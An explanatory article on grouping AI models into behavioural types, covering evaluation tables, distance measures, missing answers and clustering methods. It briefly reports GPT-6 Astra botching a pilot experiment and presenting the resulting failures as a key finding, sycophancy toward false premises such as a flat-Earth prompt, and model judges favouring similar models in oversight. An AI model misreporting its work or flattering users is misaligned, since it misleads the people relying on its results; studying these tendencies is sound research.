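# Grouping AI models into behavioural types from evaluation profiles

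## What it means to sort AI models into behavioural types

Sorting AI models into behavioural types means giving many models the same test questions, recording their responses, and using statistical methods to find which models respond alike. "Model" here means an AI system under test, such as one release of Claude, GPT or Llama. Nearly all the published work concerns language models. Most of the methods come from psychology, where researchers have used them for more than a century to describe how people differ. For example, Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treats public AI tests as cognitive tests and each model release as a person who takes them.

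Leaderboards, the more familiar way to compare models, rank them by a score that measures how well each one performs. In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) point out that a score does not show whether two models answer in similar ways, whether a new release departs from its predecessors, or whether rival companies' models are growing more alike. Researchers need the separate results behind the score to answer those questions.

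### The table of models and items

Those results form a table with one row for each model and one column for each item. An item is a question, prompt or scenario that every model in the study answers. The whole set of items is the battery, and a model's row is its profile. The table below is an invented example. In the first four columns, a 1 means the model solved the task, and in the last two, it means the model did what the heading describes.

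| Model | Solves an equation | Solves a logic puzzle | Reads a chart | Identifies a photo | Accepts a false claim | Refuses a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Models A and B solve the two text tasks and fail the two image tasks, while C and D do the reverse. All four models solve two tasks, so a leaderboard would show them tied, but the difference matters to anyone who needs a model to read charts.

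Statisticians write N for the number of models and p for the number of items or scores per model. Here N is 4 and p is 6. Real tables usually have far more columns than rows. Qiao and colleagues, for example, gave 32 models the same 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule). Krakauer's table is an exception, with 39 models and only 14 columns, because each column holds scores on a whole benchmark. Real tables also have missing scores, since nobody runs every model on every test. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared benchmarks, it kept only a subset of them in which every pair had at least five tested models in common.

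Variance measures how widely the scores in a column spread around their mean, and is calculated as the average squared distance from it. Each column above has two 1s and two 0s, so the mean is 0.5, every score is 0.5 away from it, and the variance is 0.25, the highest possible for an item scored 0 or 1. An item that every model passes, or every model fails, has zero variance and cannot help tell the models apart. Such items are common. *FailureScope* (2026), a study of where language models go wrong, pooled 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks and used four frontier models as a filter. All four failed the same 836 tasks, and their results differed on 417, which are the only tasks that can help tell those four models apart by passes and failures.

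Correlation measures how closely two columns rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to +1. In the invented table, the equation and the logic puzzle have a correlation of +1 because the same models solve both. The equation and the chart have a correlation of −1 because each model solves exactly one of them. The equation and the false claim have a correlation of 0 because one of the two models that solve the equation accepts the claim, and so does one of the two that fail it. Rows can also be correlated. A and D differ on every item, so their profiles have a correlation of −1.

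Correlations between real benchmarks are mostly high. Epoch AI ranked models on each test and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two benchmarks have in common, so with a correlation of 0.68, models' ranks on one benchmark explain only about 46% of the variation in their ranks on the other.

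### What a total score leaves out

The main argument for rating models with a single number is that benchmarks tend to agree. Epoch AI computes the Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several of them, and gives a higher score to models that do better on the harder ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Claude Fable 5.2.

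Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each task has a checklist of points that a human employee would have to meet, and a model's score is the share of those points that its output meets. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. In October 2026 the predecessors of the two models above, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, shared the lead with an average of 65%, but they made different mistakes. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, produced a cluttered graph. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment, allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of runs returned no answer, and then treated those failures as a key finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that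 a month later none of six newer and older models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for employees.

Models with the same score on the index can also score very differently on another test. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which scored GPT-6.2 Astra at 37.6% for alignment and Fable 5.2 at 9.3%. Much of Astra's gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where it asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz distrusts measures of this kind and still considers Astra badly aligned, a disagreement that the index cannot settle.

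### Capability and tendency

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, or tendency, which is what it tends to do. Solving an equation is a capability item. Items that check whether a model refuses a harmless request, flatters the user or conceals its own mistake are tendency items. Asking permission before acting is also a tendency, because any current model can do it and the question is whether it does.

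Capabilities and tendencies need different scoring. More capability only raises the chance of passing a task, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong for a task. A model with no aversion to risk would manage a pension badly, and one with extreme aversion would never invest the money. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* therefore gives each item a lower and an upper bound on a scale from −3 to +3. Its statistical model extends the standard one for capabilities and assigns a high chance of success when a system's tendency lies between the bounds.

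*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) applied that statistical model to four tendencies: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions outside one's knowledge. Systems with similar capability profiles performed differently on tasks, in ways their tendencies predicted. Forecasts of performance improved when they included tendencies as well as capabilities.

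*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split among 18 models. The leading models had similar, often perfect, scores on abstract and causal reasoning, but they differed widely on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user who is wrong. One prompt asked for help planning a drone flight to the "ice wall" of a flat Earth. Scores for resisting such premises ranged from 0.25 for Grok-4 to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B. These scores are rough, because the battery had only 21 prompts for four broad areas, which leaves few for any single trait, and because Claude Opus 4.1 graded all the answers, including its own.

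The two sorts of item can be hard to tell apart. A model may accept a false claim because it defers to the user or because it lacks the relevant fact. The second explanation is very unlikely for any of the 18 models on the flat Earth prompt, but it would be plausible for a false claim about the dose of an obscure drug.

Mixing capability and tendency items also affects which models are grouped together. In the invented table, A groups with B and C with D on the four capability tasks, but A groups with C and B with D on the two tendency items. Across all six items, A differs from B on two and from C on four, so the combined grouping matches the one based on tasks, but only because the table has more tasks than tendency items.

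### Types and dimensions

A researcher can simplify a table of evaluation profiles, in which each row is a model, by merging rows or columns. Merging rows produces behavioural types, which are groups of models whose profiles resemble each other more than they resemble those of other models. Clustering sorts models into such groups without defining the groups in advance. It requires a measure of the distance between two profiles, and several are in use.

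*A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) grouped models into six clusters by how they mark programming students' work. One cluster holds DeepSeek's two models, deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner, which both often give the intermediate mark of 0.5. Another holds GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 3.5, whose atypical marks fitted none of the other groups. The DeepSeek pair looks like a type, but the other two models may be together only because neither fitted elsewhere, since two models can each be unlike the rest without being like each other.

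Merging columns produces a few dimensions. Each is a scale that combines many items, and every model has a position on it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large dimension, general capability, and a much smaller one, "Claudiness", that was barely larger than random data would produce. Models high in Claudiness are good at agentic tasks (jobs in which a model acts in many steps, often with software tools) and weak at vision and mathematics. Any model can have more or less Claudiness, so the scale does not split models into Claudes and others.

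Sorting models into types is a stronger claim than placing them on a scale, because it implies that few models fall between the groups. People call each other "tall" or "short" even though heights have no gap in the middle. The models in the invented table could form a text type and an image type, or they could lie on a single scale with A and B at one end and C and D at the other. A fifth model that solved one text task and one image task would sit halfway along the scale and belong to neither type. Formal tests can help distinguish types from a scale, but they need many more than five models.

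Some "types" in the literature come from neither procedure. Pei and colleagues also gave each model a label based on the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which assigns people to one of sixteen personality types. Eleven of the 18 models came out as ISTJ ("Inspector") and five as ESTJ ("Executive"). The categories were fixed in advance, so the exercise could not discover new groups. The labels also leave out a lot of information. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 are both ESTJ, but their sycophancy scores are at opposite ends of the range.

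### What groupings are for

The simplest use is to summarise the results. Thirty-two models and 10,000 prompts give 320,000 responses and 496 pairs of models to compare, which is too much for anyone to take in by reading. A handful of groups, or a map with similar models close together, lets a person see which models are alike.

Predicting how a new model will behave is a much harder standard for a grouping than producing tidy-looking clusters. If the model's answers to a few items place it in a known group, that group's record suggests how it will respond to items it hasn't yet been tested on. Testing such predictions requires holding out some models. *FailureScope* does this, and sets out to predict failures on the held-out models from behavioural signatures.

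Groupings can also help people choose models that make different mistakes. A school that wants a second opinion on a student's program gains little from a second model that marks just like the first. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* notes that models in the same one of its six clusters may be redundant as judges, while models from different clusters bring different approaches. However, models can give similar marks because they are all accurate or because they make the same mistakes, and only comparing their marks with a set of correct ones can show which is the case.

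Behavioural similarity can also help trace a model's ancestry. Developers often build a model from an earlier one, and don't always disclose it. Qiao and colleagues describe two tools for tracing these origins: LLMmap, which picks out prompts whose answers distinguish one model version from another, and LLM DNA, which draws up a family tree from models' responses. In their data, 21 of the 32 models had their nearest neighbour in the same model family, compared with about five expected by chance. A family here means models from one developer or one line of descent, which share data, code or training methods. That is a strong signal, but the other 11 models had their nearest neighbour in a different family, and several of these cases involved recent GPT, Gemini and Qwen models. A close resemblance is therefore a reason to investigate a model's origins, but it can't establish them alone.

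### Few models, many items

The main difficulty with all of this is the shape of the table, which has few models and many items. *FailureScope*, for example, has 18 models and 2,664 tasks. With so few rows, columns can correlate by chance. If four models take two unrelated items and two models pass each one, the items will correlate perfectly, at +1 or −1, one time in three. Models are also related. The 32 that Qiao and colleagues tested come from six families, and eight of them are Claude releases, which provide much less evidence than eight independent models would. The researcher also chooses the items, and a different choice can produce different groups, as it did in the invented table. Published results already conflict. The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a method for rating what test items demand of a model, contrasts a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues that found three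 underlying abilities (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with one by Ilić from the same year that found a single general ability. It attributes the conflict to preconditions that such studies have not met, one of which is a battery broad enough to cover most of the abilities that matter.

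## Turning test results into profiles and distances

To group models, a study must first reduce each pair of profiles to one number, the distance between them. This requires several choices, from how to score an answer to which formula to use, and most of them can change which models are closest.

### Scoring the answers

Scoring is easiest when an item has a right answer. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and sent every solution to the site's automatic judge. Accepted solutions scored 1, and all other responses, including those with no code, scored 0.

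Many tendency items have no right answer. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measured the cultural values of 20 models with 224 short scenarios, each offering two defensible courses of action. Half the scenarios offer a more religious and a more secular option, and the other half offer a choice between obedience and personal freedom. A model's score is the share of its choices on the secular or freer side. Each item's options always appeared in the same order, and in the 141 items where a simple word check could tell the two sides apart, the secular or freer side came second 129 times. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score high on both scales, whatever the scenarios were about. An earlier pilot found no substantial effect of order, but no record remains of how many items or models it covered.

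Free-text answers need a grader, which is often another model. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models that made the same mistakes as them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Judged scores therefore partly reflect how much each model resembles the judge.

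### Averaging repeated runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a pass on one run and a fail on the next. Averaging several runs replaces the 0 or 1 in a cell with a pass rate. If a model's true pass rate on an item is r, the average of R runs has a variance of r(1 − r)/R.

This noise makes models look further apart than they are. If two copies of one model each pass an item half the time, then with one run each they disagree half the time, and the expected squared difference between their scores is 0.5. With five runs each it falls to 0.1, but no finite number of runs would bring it to the true value of zero.

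How much repetition helps depends on how many items are uncertain in this way. Zhou and colleagues ran every problem five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. They split the variance of a model's total score into two parts:

variance of the score = (1/p) × (B + W/R)

Here p is the number of items, B is the variance of pass rates between items, and W is the average variance between runs of the same item. More runs shrink only the W term. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by at most 14%, so anyone estimating performance on new items gains more from adding items. Repetition helps more when measuring the distance between two profiles on a fixed set of items. Profiles are meant to record differences between items, so the only unwanted variation is the noise between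 runs, which repetition reduces.

Repeating a scenario adds almost no information when the model's output barely varies. Didenko and colleagues ran each scenario 30 or 50 times at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness. The median model gave the same answer on about 99.5% of runs. Its thousands of responses carried about as much information as 227 independent ones, or roughly one per scenario.

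### Refusals and missing answers

Some cells stay empty because the model refuses, returns nothing or gives an answer that fits none of the options. Statisticians distinguish gaps that occur completely at random from gaps that depend on what is missing. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates both, giving exceeded rate limits as an example of the first kind and items that trigger a model's safety mechanisms as an example of the second. Dropping either kind loses data, but dropping the second also distorts the profile.

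Missing responses are sometimes too rare to matter much. In the English version of *GYROval*, 1.79% of the 148,500 responses were unusable. Nearly all of these were blank or garbled, and only 51 were explicit refusals. Didenko and colleagues excluded the unusable responses and, as a check, repeated the analysis with each gap filled by the item's most common answer.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gaps. Nine models each took seven psychological questionnaires five times in Chinese and five times in English. The questionnaires have 157 items in total, on personality, moral views, attitudes to social hierarchy and similar subjects. Models could answer "N/A" when a statement had no stable equivalent for an AI. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had the lowest non-answer rate, 1.94%, or about three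 items per sitting. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest, 37.81%, or about 59 items. Every model skipped more items in English than in Chinese. Models skipped 36% of the items on one extraversion scale, but under 3.4% of those on dominance, moral disengagement or sadistic impulse.

These rates understate how often the models declined. The software sent each question up to five times and kept the first valid answer, so a non-answer means five failures in a row. If attempts are independent, a model that declines an item on 80% of attempts gets a non-answer 33% of the time (0.8⁵), while one that declines on half of attempts gets a non-answer only 3% of the time. Retrying therefore exaggerates the contrast between models that refuse consistently and those that refuse occasionally.

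A researcher must then decide what to put in the empty cells. Zhou and colleagues give a response without code a zero, which is reasonable because the user gets no working program whether the code is missing or broken. On a questionnaire, a zero would turn "this does not apply to me" into an extreme answer, and Shao and colleagues never use zeros.

Dropping every item that any model skipped would remove mostly items on subjects such as sociability, emotional stability and loyalty, so the profile would cover less of the models' behaviour. Comparing each pair of models on the items both answered keeps more data, but the distances for different pairs are then based on different items. Two models may look close only because one of them skipped the items on which they would have differed.

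Filling a gap with the other models' average answer has the opposite fault, because it substitutes a typical response for a missing one. A model that skipped 59 of 157 items would receive the group's average on all 59, so its unusual behaviour would move its profile towards the centre of the group.

To sort models into groups, Shao and colleagues fill missing scores with the average and add a second set of columns recording which items each model skipped, giving both sets equal weight. Using only the pattern of non-answers, a classifier identified which of the nine models had taken the questionnaires in 67% to 78% of cases, compared with 11% by guessing. Accuracy was 81% to 83% with scored answers alone and about 84% with both, so for this purpose the non-answers mostly repeat information in the scores.

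A model that skips items on one battery may not do so on another. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that the conditions under which models opted out changed from one study to the next, with no clear pattern by model family. Shao and colleagues also saw large differences within families. Gemini-2.5-Flash skipped 16.84% of items, nearly nine times the rate of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

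### Putting the columns on one scale

Columns with wider ranges have more influence on most distance measures. One of the seven questionnaires uses a scale from 0 to 10 and two others use 1 to 5. Two models at opposite ends of the longer scale differ by 10, which adds 100 to their squared distance, while models at opposite ends of the shorter scale differ by 4, which adds only 16.

Shao and colleagues correct this by using the limits of each scale to rescale its scores. If L is the lowest possible score and U the highest, a score s becomes (s − L)/(U − L), which lies between 0 and 1. A 3 on the scale from 1 to 5 and a 5 on the scale from 0 to 10 both become 0.5.

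The other common method is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every column then has the same spread, so an item on which models barely differ counts as much as one on which they differ widely. With few models, this can exaggerate trivial differences. Suppose eight of nine models have the same score on an item and the ninth differs. After standardising, the ninth is always 2.83 standard deviations from the mean, whether the original gap was 0.01 or the full scale. Shao and colleagues standardise in this way before grouping their nine models. They include the columns for skipped items, so an item that only one model ever skipped has the same weight however often that model skipped it.

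### Level and shape

A profile has a level, which is the model's average score, and a shape, which is the pattern of highs and lows around that average. Consider three models that take four tests:

X = (0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8)

Y = (0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4)

Z = (0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9)

X and Z have the same level, 0.85. X and Y have the same shape, since both do slightly better on tests one and three. Which pair is closer depends on the formula. For profiles x and y, with sums running over all the items, the three usual distances are:

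Euclidean distance = √Σ(xⱼ − yⱼ)²

Cosine distance = 1 − Σxⱼyⱼ / (√Σxⱼ² × √Σyⱼ²)

Correlation distance = 1 − Σ(xⱼ − x̄)(yⱼ − ȳ) / (√Σ(xⱼ − x̄)² × √Σ(yⱼ − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two models' average scores. Correlation distance is cosine distance computed after subtracting each model's average from its scores. It ranges from 0 for profiles with identical shapes to 2 for profiles with opposite shapes.

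| Pair | Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.80 | 0.0013 | 0 |
| X and Z | 0.20 | 0.0069 | 2 |
| Y and Z | 0.82 | 0.0143 | 2 |

Euclidean distance pairs X with Z, the two strong models. Correlation distance pairs X with Y and puts Z as far from both as possible. Cosine distance also pairs X with Y, but all its values are tiny. It ignores a profile's overall size but does not subtract its average, so profiles made only of positive scores point in much the same direction.

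*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* gives an identity that separates the two ingredients exactly:

squared Euclidean distance = squared distance between shapes + p × (difference in levels)²

For X and Y this is 0.64 = 0 + 4 × 0.4², which comes entirely from the difference in level. For X and Z it is 0.04 = 0.04 + 0, which comes entirely from the difference in shape. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) applies the identity to 1,018 models and 10,000 texts, where each cell holds the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a text. One reason to remove the level in that setting is that the average squared distance between shapes is approximately twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, provided both models fit the texts well. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response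 Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) extends the method to responses to prompts.

No such theorem applies to test scores, so whether to keep or remove the level depends on the question. Someone choosing a model to do a job needs to know its level. Removing the level makes sense when looking for models with the same relative strengths, or when the level may be an artefact, as it would be for a model that tends to pick the second option in *GYROval*.

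Removing the level also makes the result more sensitive to noise. If each score in the example came from 100 questions, the gap of 0.1 between X's results on two tests would have a standard error of about 0.05. Correlation distance would then depend entirely on differences only about twice their standard error. Closeness under several distances is safer evidence that two models are similar. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the closest pair in Shao and colleagues' data under both cosine and correlation distance.

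Differences in item difficulty cause another problem. Most models do well on easy items and badly on hard ones, so nearly all profiles correlate. Suppose two models score (0.95, 0.85, 0.15, 0.05) and (0.85, 0.95, 0.05, 0.15). Their correlation is 0.97. If the average scores of all the models tested are (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1), subtracting those averages leaves two opposite patterns, with a correlation of −1. The subtraction doesn't change the Euclidean distance between the models, because it lowers both models' scores on each item by the same amount.

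### Agreement on errors

Accurate models agree on most items simply because they are usually right. To find out whether models share weaknesses, a measure has to allow for this. Goel and colleagues start from error consistency, which earlier researchers devised to compare image classifiers with people. Let A be the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong, and let a₁ and a₂ be their accuracies. Two models whose errors were unrelated would agree on a share E of the items:

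E = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

error consistency = (A − E)/(1 − E)

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Two unrelated models agree on 82% of items if both have 90% accuracy, and on 50% if both have 50% accuracy. Two models with 90% accuracy that agree on 90% of items therefore get a value of only 0.44. Two models with 50% accuracy would get the same value by agreeing on 72%.

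Error consistency treats two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they chose different wrong answers. Goel and colleagues' own measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), compares the answers themselves. For each item it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The average over all items replaces A. The chance term becomes:

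E = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(m − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the number of options in an item. The final formula is the same as before, and subtracting its result from 1 gives a distance. Across 130 models, CAPA was higher among more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

The factor 1/(m − 1) assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, which is often false. If 80% of wrong answers to a four-option question fall on one option and 10% on each of the others, two unrelated models that both get it wrong will match 66% of the time, not 33%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on a leaderboard's questions, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, against 13% for random choices. Some of that excess may arise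 because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this in a study of 38 models. For each pair, they use the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question match by chance. They also compare each of one model's five runs with each of the other's, which keeps information that using only each model's most common answer would lose. Because the correction counts a mistake that nearly all models make as chance, two models can have a low value even if they often fail together, as long as the rest fail with them.

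### Distances between texts

Qiao and colleagues avoid scoring altogether. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that a separate language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compare their 32 models in three ways:

- The mean per-prompt distance takes the Euclidean distance between two models' responses to the same prompt and averages it over all 10,000 prompts.
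- The compressed distance starts from the same 10,000 values for each pair. It combines them into one score that gives more weight to prompts on which some pairs are much further apart than others.
- The Gromov–Wasserstein distance ignores which response belongs to which prompt. It measures how far apart a model's own responses are from one another, and looks for the matching between two models' responses that makes those internal distances agree best.

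As noted earlier, 21 models had their nearest neighbour in their own family under the mean distance. The number fell to 17 with the compressed distance and 14 with Gromov–Wasserstein, still well above chance. The fall suggests that much of the family resemblance lies in how models answer particular prompts, which Gromov–Wasserstein does not measure. However, Gromov–Wasserstein takes so much computation that Qiao and colleagues used only 256 prompts for it, and the smaller sample may explain part of the drop.

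The embeddings came from a Qwen model, which might have favoured the five Qwen models in the study. Qiao and colleagues therefore recalculated the mean distance with three other text encoders, none from a developer whose models they were testing. Depending on the encoder, 19, 21 or 22 models had a nearest neighbour in their own family, and the ranking of all 496 pairs correlated with the original at 0.92 to 0.93. All four encoders identified the same two outliers, GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-72B. The results are therefore not specific to one encoder, but every version used the same single response to each prompt, so all of them still include random variation between runs.

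Models that write similar text don't necessarily make similar mistakes. Tieman and Markou measured embedding distances between models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with the models' shared errors on ten benchmarks. After adjusting for accuracy, they found almost no relationship (a rank correlation of −0.02). The correlation was slightly stronger, at −0.15, for a distance based on how well one model's text helps a program compress another's, with more distant models sharing fewer errors.

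## Clustering models and choosing the number of groups

Once researchers have a distance for every pair of models, they can sort the models into groups. Most studies of language models use k-means or hierarchical clustering. Latent class analysis, which is common in psychology, works from yes/no answers instead of distances. Any of these methods can divide models that have no natural groups, so researchers have to justify the number of groups they report.

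### K-means

K-means starts from a table of profiles and a number of groups, k, which the researcher sets in advance. It has four steps:

1. Choose k starting points, called centres. These are often the profiles of k models picked at random.
2. Assign each model to the nearest centre, using Euclidean distance.
3. Move each centre to the average profile of the models assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no model changes group.

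The result is a group label for every model and an average profile for every group. The within-group sum of squares, W, is the total squared distance between the models and their group centres. Steps 2 and 3 never increase W, so the procedure always stops, but not always at the grouping with the lowest W.

Suppose five models take a text test and an image test, each marked out of 10:

A = (9, 1), B = (8, 2), C = (2, 8), D = (1, 9), E = (6, 5)

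If k is 2 and the centres start at A and D, k-means puts E in the same group as A and B, and W is 14.3. If the centres start at A and B, it puts E in the same group as C and D, and W is 23.7. Researchers therefore run k-means from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest W. In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) used 50 starts to group 25 models by embeddings of their written reasoning.

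K-means works best when the groups are compact and round. Scrucca, Saqr and colleagues (2023) warn in *An introduction and tutorial to model-based clustering in education* that k-means may need several round clusters to cover a single elongated group. Benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together, which stretches AI models out along a line from weak to strong, and k-means then cuts that line into sections.

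### Hierarchical clustering

Hierarchical clustering needs only the distances between models, and the researcher can choose the number of groups afterwards. Each model starts as its own group. The method merges the two closest groups, recalculates the distances, and repeats until all the models are in one group, which takes N − 1 merges for N models. It never undoes a merge, so a poor early merge affects all the later ones.

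The method also needs a rule, called a linkage, for the distance between two groups. Average linkage takes the mean distance between members of one group and members of the other. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, used it with cosine distance to group 25 models by how they play strategic games. Ward linkage merges the two groups that add least to W. For groups of n₁ and n₂ models:

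increase in W = n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) × squared distance between the two centres

The output is a tree diagram, or dendrogram. Each model is a leaf at the bottom, and the height at which two groups join shows how far apart they were. With average linkage on the five models above, A joins B and C joins D, both at a height of 1.4. E joins A and B at 4.3, and the two remaining groups join at 8.5.

Cutting the tree at a chosen height gives the groups. A cut at height 6 gives two groups, {A, B, E} and {C, D}, while a cut at 3 leaves E on its own. Analysts often cut where there is a large gap between one join and the next.

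Only the heights of the joins show distance. The order of the leaves is partly arbitrary, because the two branches at any join can swap places. A drawing could show E right beside C, although their branches do not meet until a height of 8.5.

The clustering method can change the groups a great deal. With three groups, k-means divided the 25 models that Chetlapalli and colleagues tested into sets of 12, 8 and 5. Hierarchical clustering of the same models put Grok 4.3 in a group by itself.

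### Latent class analysis

Latent class analysis is a statistical model of how a table of yes/no results arises. It assumes that each AI model belongs to one of K hidden classes, and that each class has its own probability of a 1 on every item. The probability of a complete profile x₁, …, xₚ is:

P(x₁, …, xₚ) = Σₖ πₖ × Πⱼ ρⱼₖ^xⱼ × (1 − ρⱼₖ)^(1 − xⱼ)

Here πₖ is the share of models in class k, and ρⱼₖ is the probability that a member of class k gets a 1 on item j. The sum runs over the classes and the product over the items. Multiplying the items' probabilities assumes local independence, which means that within a class, knowing a model's result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another. Two nearly identical questions would break this assumption.

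The usual way to fit the statistical model is the expectation-maximisation algorithm:

1. Start with guesses for the class shares and the item probabilities.
2. Use them to calculate each model's probability of belonging to each class.
3. Recalculate the shares and item probabilities, giving each model a weight in each class equal to its probability of belonging there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

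The output includes a membership probability for every model. Suppose two classes are equally common, and members of the strong class have a 90% chance of passing each item while members of the weak class have a 20% chance. A model passes the first two items and fails the third. The chance of that result is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 in the strong class and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 in the weak one, so the model has a 72% probability of being in the strong class.

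With more items, the same pass rate makes the class assignment nearly certain. If the model passes 20 items out of 30, the odds in favour of the strong class are about 10,800 to 1, even though a pass rate of 67% is typical of neither class. High membership probabilities on a long battery are therefore weak evidence that the classes are real.

The number of quantities to estimate grows quickly. There are K − 1 free class shares, because the shares must add up to 1, and one probability for each item in each class:

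number of parameters = (K − 1) + Kp

Three classes and 100 items need 2 + 300 = 302 parameters. If 30 models are spread evenly over the three classes, each item probability is estimated from the results of only ten models.

Short batteries also limit how many classes a model can estimate. *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026) applies the method to AI-written descriptions of imaginary people, coded on five yes/no features. Five features allow 32 patterns of answers, and the proportions of those patterns supply 31 independent numbers. A five-class model has 29 parameters, just under that limit, but a six-class model has 35, which is more than the data can determine.

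### Choosing the number of groups

W cannot settle the number of groups, k, because it tends to fall as k rises and reaches zero when every model has its own group. One informal rule is to look for an "elbow", the value of k after which W falls much more slowly. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) call this rule statistical folklore. Three common methods are more formal.

The silhouette compares how tight a group is with how far it lies from the others, as Trauwaert, Rousseeuw and Kaufman explain in *Some Silhouette-Based Graphics for Clustering Interpretation*. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group:

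s = (b − a)/max(a, b)

The silhouette value s is near 1 for a model much closer to its own group than to any other, near 0 for one on a border, and negative for one closer to another group. A model alone in its group scores 0 by convention. Researchers average s over all the models and usually pick the k with the highest average. For the five models above, the average is 0.67 with two groups and 0.56 with three, so two is the better choice by this measure.

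The silhouette is defined only for two or more groups, so it can never indicate that the data have no groups. Suppose 11 models have evenly spaced scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11. K-means with k = 3 still returns three groups, such as 1–4, 5–8 and 9–11, because step 2 assigns every model to some centre and the procedure never checks for gaps between groups. These groups account for 89% of the variance in the scores, and their average silhouette is 0.48.

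A method that can report no groups may disagree sharply with the silhouette. *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (2026) sorted about 5,000 students by their study habits. Five groups scored best on the silhouette and a similar index taken together, with an average silhouette of 0.33. HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones, labelled every student as noise.

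Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed the gap statistic, which compares W with its null distribution, the values it takes in simulated data that have no groups:

Gap(k) = average of log W in the simulated data − log W in the real data

A common choice is to simulate each column by drawing values uniformly from its observed range. The usual rule is to choose the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) minus an allowance for simulation error. This k can be 1, meaning no separate groups were found.

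The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) applies to statistical models such as latent class analysis. It rewards fit and penalises extra parameters:

BIC = 2ℓ − v × log N

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted statistical model gives to the data, and v is the number of parameters. A higher BIC is better in this version, though some software reverses the sign. In an example with 717 schoolchildren, Scrucca and colleagues got a BIC of −4,521 for three groups and −4,527 for four, and chose three. BIC can favour a single group, and they recommend fitting a one-group model first as a baseline.

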